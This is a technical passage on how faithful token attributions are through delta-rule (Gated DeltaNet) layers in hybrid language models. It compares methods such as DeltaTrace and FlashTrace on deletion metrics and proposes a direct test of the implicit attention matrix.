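Relevance propagation avoids rollout's main problem by following the vectors instead of multiplying scalar weights. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows why multiplying inputs by their gradients fails to conserve relevance in softmax attention. A token affects the output directly, as content, and indirectly, through the attention weights. The indirect route adds a term that depends on how the attention scores vary with the content. The paper removes this term by treating the weights as constants, which also gives the query side a relevance of exactly zero.

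Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do the same with the parameters of Mamba's recurrence. The relevance score given earlier for delta-rule layers follows this approach by holding A constant.

The scores then add up to the correct total, but a token that only erases receives a score of zero. In the example of the empty output, both tokens receive zero and the readout has zero relevance to distribute, so conservation holds even though the explanation omits the cause of the empty output. Scores can therefore satisfy conservation without predicting what happens when a token is removed.

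Mamba has the same problem, because a token with a large step size and zero input clears a channel's state but gets no credit. MambaLRP's good results in deletion tests are still evidence that holding the weights fixed works in practice. But those tasks mostly depend on content that is present, so they are weaker evidence for text that states a fact and later cancels it.

### Softmax patterns are frozen too

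Much of this criticism also applies to softmax attention, whose weights depend on the input just as A does. Standard circuit analysis holds those weights fixed because the layer's output is then linear in the content it moves. The resulting split of the output is exact for those weights, and A can be defended in the same way.

Work on transformers shows what this approach can miss. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extended Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how learned features inside a model influence one another. The original graphs froze the attention patterns, so they did not show why a head attended to a particular token, which made them useless for many prompts. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a second mention of "Aunt Sally". The original graph showed that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but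 not how the model had located that token.

Kamath and colleagues addressed this gap by splitting each attention score into interactions between query features and key features. They then removed a feature for names of aunts and uncles from the key side of selected heads, leaving the values unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. No one could have predicted this result from a graph with frozen attention weights.

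The same split would be harder in a delta-rule layer, because a weight involves more than one query and one key. Without decay, it satisfies

A_ij = β_j k_jᵀq_i − Σ_{m=j+1}^{i} β_j (k_jᵀk_m) A_im

The first term compares the query with token j's key, as a softmax attention score does. Each term in the sum compares token j's key with a later token's key. An analyst would therefore also have to explain the overlaps between keys, and linearise the convolution, activation and normalisation that produce the keys.

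The comparison with softmax can be made exact for removal. Let w_im be the softmax weight of token m at token i, and o_i^(−m) the head's output without token m. If all other queries, keys and values stay the same, the effect of token m is

w_im (v_m − o_i^(−m))

This has the same form as A_im (v_m − p_m), a weight times the difference between the token's value and what it displaces. A softmax token with a value of zero and a weight of 0.9 cuts the head's output to a tenth of what it would be without the token, yet its weight times its value is zero. Weight times value therefore misses suppression in softmax attention as well as in the delta rule.

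A softmax token leaves the ratios between the other weights unchanged, so the row still shows which content would gain weight if that token were removed. A delta-rule token suppresses particular content and can reduce its weight to exactly zero, in which case the row contains no trace of what would return. The defence therefore works well for heads that mostly accumulate and retrieve, where p_m is small beside v_m, but is weak for heads that mainly replace or cancel earlier content. An analyst can distinguish the two kinds of head by comparing the lengths of p_m and v_m at the tokens with large weights.

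### Separate scores for writing and erasing

A simple repair is to report the two parts of the formula for switching off a write separately. Token m's writing score at token i is the vector A_im v_m, and its erasing score is −A_im p_m. In the three-token example, token 2 gets 0.3 v_2 for writing and −0.18 v_1 for erasing. In the empty-output example, token 2 gets zero for writing and −v for erasing, which shows that the output is empty because of token 2's erasure.

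The erasing score must use the net amount erased. Yang and colleagues describe the update as removing all the old content at the key and then writing a blend of old and new. If the score counted only the removal, a token with β_m = 0.01 would seem to erase nearly all the old content, even though the write immediately restores 99% of it. Multiplying p_m by A_im avoids this problem because A_im already includes the write strength β_m.

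One backward pass can produce both scores for every token. In *ReWY*, Zhang and colleagues write DeltaNet and its relatives as one recurrence with separate erase and write gates, which both equal β in DeltaNet. Using a separate copy of β for each gate therefore leaves the output unchanged but gives each copy its own gradient. Multiplying each gradient by β_m gives the two scores, summed over all later readouts and weighted by each readout's effect on the answer. The readouts are linear in each copy, so the scores are exact up to the readouts and approximate only for the computation after them.

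To include changes in the keys as well, the gradient has to pass through the triangular matrix T. Differentiating (I + L)U = diag(β)V gives

dU = (I + L)⁻¹ [d(diag(β)V) − (dL)U]

The term with dL contains the changes in the overlaps between keys, which are left out when A is held constant. Training code already computes these gradients, so including this term needs no new algorithm, but the flat regions described above remain a problem.

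When several tokens erase the same content, we still have to choose which of them to credit. Suppose token 1 writes v at the key k, tokens 2 and 3 each write zero there with strength 1, and token 3 reads with the query k. The equation for A_ij above assigns the whole erasure to token 3, because A_32 is zero. If we instead follow the content forward from token 1, we assign the whole erasure to token 2, because nothing remained for token 3 to erase. Removing either token's zero write alone doesn't change the output, because the other still erases v.

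Splitting joint effects equally between the tokens involved is a compromise, but the scores still sum to the output. In the three-token example, tokens 1 and 2 would each take half of the −0.18 v_1, which gives 0.91 v_1 to token 1 and 0.3 v_2 − 0.09 v_1 to token 2. In the empty-output example, token 1 would get 0.5v and token 2 would get −0.5v, which shows that the output is empty because two contributions cancel. But neither score is the effect of removing that token, which is 0 for token 1 and −v for token 2.

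## Measured faithfulness of attributions through delta-rule layers

The evidence on faithfulness is indirect, because none of the studies below removes tokens and compares the effect with the weights in the delta-rule matrix A. It comes from an attribution method that passes through Gated DeltaNet layers without forming A, and from experiments on what image tokens write to the memory. The main results are for the 4B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5, which have 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 softmax layers.

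### How DeltaTrace divides a measured difference

DeltaTrace, the method of Liang and colleagues, starts from a deletion. The model scores a stored response twice, once after the original prompt and once after a reference prompt in which an end-of-sequence token (EOS) replaces every token to be explained. The response is the same in both runs. With F for the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the method explains

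ΔF = F(original prompt) − F(reference prompt)

If F is −20 with the original prompt and −95 with the reference, DeltaTrace divides the difference of 75 among the replaced tokens. A token supports the response if its score is positive and opposes it if its score is negative.

Gradients can be inaccurate over large changes, so DeltaTrace replaces each derivative with a secant slope, the change in an operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. Suppose the input to the sigmoid that produces a write strength β rises from 0 in the reference run to 4.6 in the original run, so β rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Multiplying the input change by the gradient at the original run gives a rise of only 0.046, while multiplying it by the secant slope gives the full 0.49. One backward pass propagates these slopes to the token embeddings, and multiplying the results by the embedding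 differences gives scores that sum exactly to ΔF.

In a Gated DeltaNet layer, DeltaTrace's backward pass has terms for the values, keys, queries, write strengths and decay gates, so it includes effects that the implicit attention matrix A alone leaves out. It processes the text in chunks of 64 tokens and doesn't store a token-to-token matrix, so its memory use grows in proportion to the text's length.

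### Why it averages two orderings

When both factors of a product change, there is more than one exact way to divide the product's change between them. Suppose a write strength rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and in one channel the difference it multiplies, between the new value and the old content, rises from 1 to 3. The correction written to memory then rises from 0.2 to 2.4. Changing the write strength first attributes 0.6 of the 2.2 increase to it, and changing it last attributes 1.8. DeltaTrace runs its recurrence rule with both orderings and averages the results, which attributes 1.2 to the write strength and 1.0 to the difference.

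One ordering alone can miss an erasure completely. In the earlier example of a token that only erases, if masking sets the first token's value and the eraser's write strength to zero, the readout is zero in both the original and masked runs. One of DeltaTrace's orderings gives both tokens a score of zero, while the other gives the first token v and the eraser −v. Averaging the orderings gives 0.5v and −0.5v, which is the equal split of a joint effect described earlier.

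When three or more factors change, two orderings don't cover all the possibilities. Suppose a token's value, its write strength and the match between its key and a later query all rise from 0 to 1, so the readout also rises from 0 to 1. One ordering credits the whole change to the value and the other to the query, so their average gives the write strength nothing, although the readout depends equally on all three factors. Averaging over all six orderings would give each factor a third. The scores sum to ΔF either way, but each token's score depends partly on which orderings are averaged.

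### RISE and MAS

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, a method designed for models that reason at length before answering (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*). Both papers use the deletion metrics RISE and MAS, where lower scores are better.

RISE is a deletion test that removes the highest-scoring tokens first. DeltaTrace's tests replace the tokens with EOS in 20 steps and recompute the log-probability of the same response after each step. The evaluation code rescales the log-probability so that the full prompt gives 1 and the fully masked prompt gives 0, and RISE is the area under the curve. With only four steps, a good ranking might give scores of 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, for an area of 0.3, while a poor one might give 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, for an area of 0.7.

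MAS (Magnitude Aligned Scoring) also measures whether the sizes of the scores are right. At each step, it adds the gap between the remaining response score and the share of attribution still on unmasked tokens. If the good ranking's attribution shares fall in step with the response, MAS is also 0.3. If the ranking is the same but the tokens have nearly equal scores, the remaining shares are about 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and MAS rises to 0.5. Liang and colleagues describe this version, which uses the remaining share. Pan and colleagues print a formula that compares the response with the share already removed, which would penalise a perfect match.

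Neither RISE nor MAS is well suited to tokens that oppose the response. The evaluation code prevents the curve from rising, so the curve doesn't show when removing a token makes the response more likely. MAS also sets DeltaTrace's negative scores to zero. RISE can still reward a method for ranking opposing tokens last, but it does not measure whether their negative scores are the right size.

### Results on Qwen3.5-9B

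The tests used 1,243 examples. Needle tasks require retrieving several of the numbers hidden in unrelated text, variable tracking requires following chains of assignments, and HotpotQA and MoreHopQA require combining facts from several passages. DeltaTrace had lower RISE than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks and lower MAS on 12. The table includes all the tasks where DeltaTrace did worse on either metric.

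| Task | RISE: FlashTrace | RISE: DeltaTrace | MAS: FlashTrace | MAS: DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needles, 2 keys | 0.0982 | 0.0996 | 0.2549 | 0.1306 |
| Needles, 4 keys | 0.1414 | 0.1579 | 0.2651 | 0.2242 |
| Needles, 8 keys | 0.3704 | 0.4028 | 0.4390 | 0.5891 |
| Variable tracking, 10 steps | 0.1537 | 0.1561 | 0.2307 | 0.2040 |
| HotpotQA | 0.2154 | 0.1470 | 0.3125 | 0.2367 |
| MATH | 0.3777 | 0.2638 | 0.4837 | 0.3368 |
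| MoreHopQA | 0.2093 | 0.1429 | 0.2894 | 0.2001 |

DeltaTrace also found more of the annotated evidence on every task that had annotations, though this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The largest gap was on HotpotQA, where a method succeeds if its top-ranked sentences, up to 30% of the text, include every supporting fact. DeltaTrace succeeded on 46 of 48 examples (95.83%) and FlashTrace on 28 (58.33%).

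Results for Qwen3-8B, which has only softmax layers, suggest that the delta-rule layers explain little of the difference between DeltaTrace and FlashTrace. Averaged over the 13 tasks, DeltaTrace's RISE was 14% lower than FlashTrace's on Qwen3.5-9B and 11% lower on Qwen3-8B. If following the memory correctly were DeltaTrace's main advantage, the gap should be much wider on the hybrid model. DeltaTrace also had higher RISE on the same three needle tasks on both models, so its weakness there probably comes from something other than its Gated DeltaNet rule. HotpotQA is an exception, because the gap in evidence found grew from about 10 percentage points on Qwen3-8B to 37.5 on Qwen3.5-9B.

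Comparing DeltaTrace with a version that holds the keys and gates fixed in the Gated DeltaNet layers would be more informative, because it would show how much the terms missing from A matter for whole answers. Liang and colleagues did not report this ablation.

### FlashTrace in a hybrid model

FlashTrace is built on softmax attention weights. It multiplies token j's transformed value vector by its weight at the target token and asks how much smaller the target vector would be without this contribution. With y for the target vector and z for the contribution, the score is

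max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. To explain a span of several tokens, FlashTrace first adds up the attention weights that the span gives to token j. It then needs only one vector calculation per source token, because the transformed value is the same for every reader. Pan and colleagues report that it explained a 5,000-token span in under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest baseline.

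FlashTrace then repeats the calculation for the reasoning tokens that received high scores, to trace their importance back to the prompt. Pan and colleagues write that this improves faithfulness significantly, but their ablation on MoreHopQA shows almost no change. RISE was 0.127 without the extra step and 0.128 with it, while MAS fell from 0.209 to 0.205.

Liang and colleagues do not say how they adapted FlashTrace to the 24 Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5-9B. Pan and colleagues define FlashTrace for standard transformers and tested it on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. According to its documentation, PyPI's *FlashTrace*, the released package requires attention projections for queries, keys, values and outputs. The documentation lists only Qwen2, Qwen3 and Llama as validated. If Liang and colleagues' version treated the Gated DeltaNet layers as passing no information between tokens, they compared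 DeltaTrace with a baseline that ignored three quarters of the layers that do.

The matrix A would fit into FlashTrace with one change. The output gate g_i and the normalisation r_i depend on the reading token, so the sum over the span has to include them. With w_i for the importance of target token i, a head's contribution from token j to the span is

W_o (s ⊙ v_j ⊙ Σ_i w_i (A_ij / r_i) g_i)

The sum is now a vector with one entry per value channel instead of a single number. Qwen3.5's softmax layers need the same change because they also have output gates.

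FlashTrace's scoring rule would still be a problem because, like Pitorro and Treviso's score in the blocking example, it can give every token zero when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. A fair test of A would therefore need a signed score. Liang and colleagues did not compare either method with one built on A.

### Removing image content from the memory

In *Just MLPs*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2026) intervened directly on the memory of Qwen3.5-4B. They saved the state of each Gated DeltaNet layer just before the first image token, let the layer process the image as usual, and then restored the saved state before the text that followed. They did this in all 24 of these layers at once. The softmax layers could still read the image tokens.

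The intervention had a limited effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from text tokens to image tokens in two of the softmax layers, the 12th and 16th of the model's 32 layers, reduced accuracy much more on RealWorldQA and MMStar, two tests of image understanding. Blocking it in the other six softmax layers instead reduced accuracy considerably less than blocking it in those two. Most of the image information needed for these tasks seems to reach the text tokens through a few softmax layers.

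The Gated DeltaNet layers may still be important for images, because the intervention removed only what their memory carried from the image to later text. The layers still mixed information among the image tokens, and the softmax layers read the result. The short convolution could also still pass information from the last few image tokens to the first text tokens.

Restoring the state also differs from setting the image columns of A to zero in the later rows. While processing the image, the layer decays and overwrites what it stored from earlier text, and restoring the state undoes this. If the image tokens had halved an earlier instruction's weight in a later readout from 0.8 to 0.4, restoring the state would return it to 0.8. The measured effect therefore combines the loss of image content with the recovery of earlier text.

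An explanation based on A can therefore describe a real transfer of information that hardly affects the answer. A row for a word in the question may put large weights on part of the image, and the head's readout does contain that content, but in this experiment the model could usually answer without it.

Jiang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *V-CoLA*, found a related pattern in Qwen3.5-9B. When they discarded all image tokens after layer 24, the model scored 2,401.6 on the image benchmark MME, compared with 2,398.2 for the full model. Discarding them after layer 12 lowered the score to 2,169.5. An attribution map over image tokens from the last eight layers would therefore explain little about the model's answers on this benchmark, even if its weights were exact.

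### Choosing image tokens from the state

Jiang and colleagues mainly wanted to speed up image processing by keeping fewer tokens. They first tried two existing methods on Qwen3.5-9B. FastV keeps the tokens that receive the most attention in a softmax layer, and DART discards tokens that closely resemble others. Neither did noticeably better than choosing tokens at random.

V-CoLA, their alternative, uses the Gated DeltaNet state. For image token t, its main score reads the final state S_L with the token's own key and compares the direction of the result with the token's value:

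(1 + cos(S_L k_t, v_t)) / 2

The score is 1 if the memory returns a vector pointing the same way as the value, and 0.5 if the two are perpendicular. A smaller part, weighted 10%, measures how much the token's update changes the direction of readouts at its own key and the next three keys. Decay alone doesn't change that direction, so this part responds only to the correction the token writes.

V-CoLA then merges neighbouring tokens instead of dropping the low-scoring ones, and discards all image tokens after layer 24. The table shows average performance as a percentage of the full model's.

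| Image tokens kept | FastV | DART | VisionZip | V-CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.5 | 95.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| 25% | 90.9 | 88.4 | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| 12.5% | 63.9 | 79.2 | 86.4 | 88.0 |

V-CoLA did best at every token budget, but VisionZip came close even though it selects tokens before they enter the language model, without using the state. Removing V-CoLA's merging step lowered its MMStar score with 12.5% of the tokens from 41.4 to 36.5, below VisionZip's 40.3. The results show that the state contains useful information about which tokens to keep, but not that reading the state is better than every other way of choosing them.

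Neither FastV's failure nor V-CoLA's success is evidence about whether the delta-rule matrix A is faithful. FastV used the attention weights of the model's first softmax layer, and Jiang and colleagues did not test a ranking based on A. V-CoLA's main score is a cosine, which measures something different from A. If two image patches write the same value at the same key with full strength, both score 1, but A gives the earlier patch a weight of zero, as in the repeated-fact example above. The cosine also ignores length, so content that has decayed to 1% of its original size can still score 1.

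### Limits of whole-model deletion tests

Replacing tokens with EOS can disturb a Gated DeltaNet layer for reasons largely unrelated to the missing words. A model may have learned to treat EOS as a change of subject and clear the memory there through the decay gate. If α falls to 0.1 at a single masked token, every earlier token loses 90% of its weight in that head. The deletion test would then wrongly attribute the effect of that loss to the masked word. Liang and colleagues do not report the gate values at masked positions. The test could reduce this risk by replacing tokens with plausible alternatives, as REAGENT, one of their baselines, does.

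The choice of EOS may also favour DeltaTrace, because the method divides the change caused by replacing tokens with EOS, and the deletion test measures the effect of the same replacement. FlashTrace, by contrast, uses no reference prompt. Repeating the test with a different replacement would show how much of DeltaTrace's lead depends on this match.

Another limitation is that Liang and colleagues scored both models on released responses that Pan and colleagues had generated with Qwen3-8B, keeping only examples with correct answers. Qwen3.5-9B was therefore tested on another model's text. The needle and variable-tracking prompts in Pan and colleagues' tests were also only 1,024 tokens long, far shorter than the contexts for which developers use delta-rule layers.

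Even a perfect deletion test of the whole model could not isolate one layer. Suppose a softmax layer retrieves a hidden number directly, while a Gated DeltaNet head gives that number a large weight but has no effect on the answer. Deleting the number ruins the answer, so a ranking based on that head's row of A would pass the test for the wrong reason. A row can also describe its own head perfectly and still score badly because a different layer produced the answer. The results of Lei and colleagues suggest that both are real risks in hybrid models.

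### A direct test of the matrix

A direct test would compute one row of A and use it to predict how removing an earlier token changes a single head's readout, before normalisation and the output gate. It would then remove the token and compare the predicted change with the measured one. Repeating the test with a matrix that leaves out the erasures, such as the one from TransformerLens's approximate formula, would show whether the erase term improves the prediction.

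For example, suppose token 1 writes that a door is open, with value v_1 and strength 0.9. Token 2 writes at the same key that it is shut, with value v_2 and strength 0.8. Token 3 writes nothing and reads with a query equal to that key. Without decay, the readout is 0.18 v_1 + 0.8 v_2. Switching off one write at a time gives these results:

| Write switched off | Measured change | Prediction from A | Prediction without erasures |
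|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | −0.18 v_1 | −0.18 v_1 | −0.9 v_1 |
| Token 2 | 0.72 v_1 − 0.8 v_2 | −0.8 v_2 | −0.8 v_2 |

The exact matrix predicts the change for token 1 correctly, while the approximate one predicts five times the real change. For token 2, both matrices leave out the old value that returns when the token's write is removed. If v_1 and v_2 are perpendicular unit vectors, this error is 67% of the length of the measured change. The earlier formula for switching off a write, A_im (v_m − p_m), corrects the error by subtracting p_2, which is 0.9 v_1 here, from v_2. The test should therefore include this formula as well as the two matrices.

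Switching off a write leaves the other keys and gates unchanged, so the formula for its effect must match the result exactly. This comparison checks the code, but not how well the method predicts the effect of removing a word from the prompt. The important test is to replace the word and rerun the model. Replacing it is better than deleting it because deletion would also shift the positions that the softmax layers use.

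Qwen3.5's first layer is a good place to start because it is a Gated DeltaNet layer and nothing before it mixes tokens. In that layer, replacing one word changes only that token's write strength and decay gate and the vectors of the four tokens that the convolution reaches. For later layers, the tester could first replace only the vector entering the layer at the chosen token, then replace the word in the prompt. The difference between the two results would show how much of the error comes from earlier layers changing the other tokens' keys and gates.

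The texts need overlapping keys, as in the earlier check of a computed matrix, so they should include both facts that later sentences revise and facts that stay the same. Comparing the matrix with a baseline that uses only the write strength and the decay since each token, β_m Γ_im, would show whether the matrix does more than favour recent tokens. For each method, the tester can report the length of the prediction error relative to the measured change, and how well the method ranks tokens by the size of their effect.

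To connect the head to the answer, the tester then inserts the changed readout into an otherwise normal run and measures the change in the answer's log-probability. Repeating this while holding the outputs of all later softmax layers at their original values would show whether those layers pass the change on or compensate for it.

The TransformerLens hooks described earlier cover much of what the test needs, since the library's Qwen3.5 adapter handles both kinds of layer, according to its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_5 module*. Computing the exact row would require separate code that includes the erasures.
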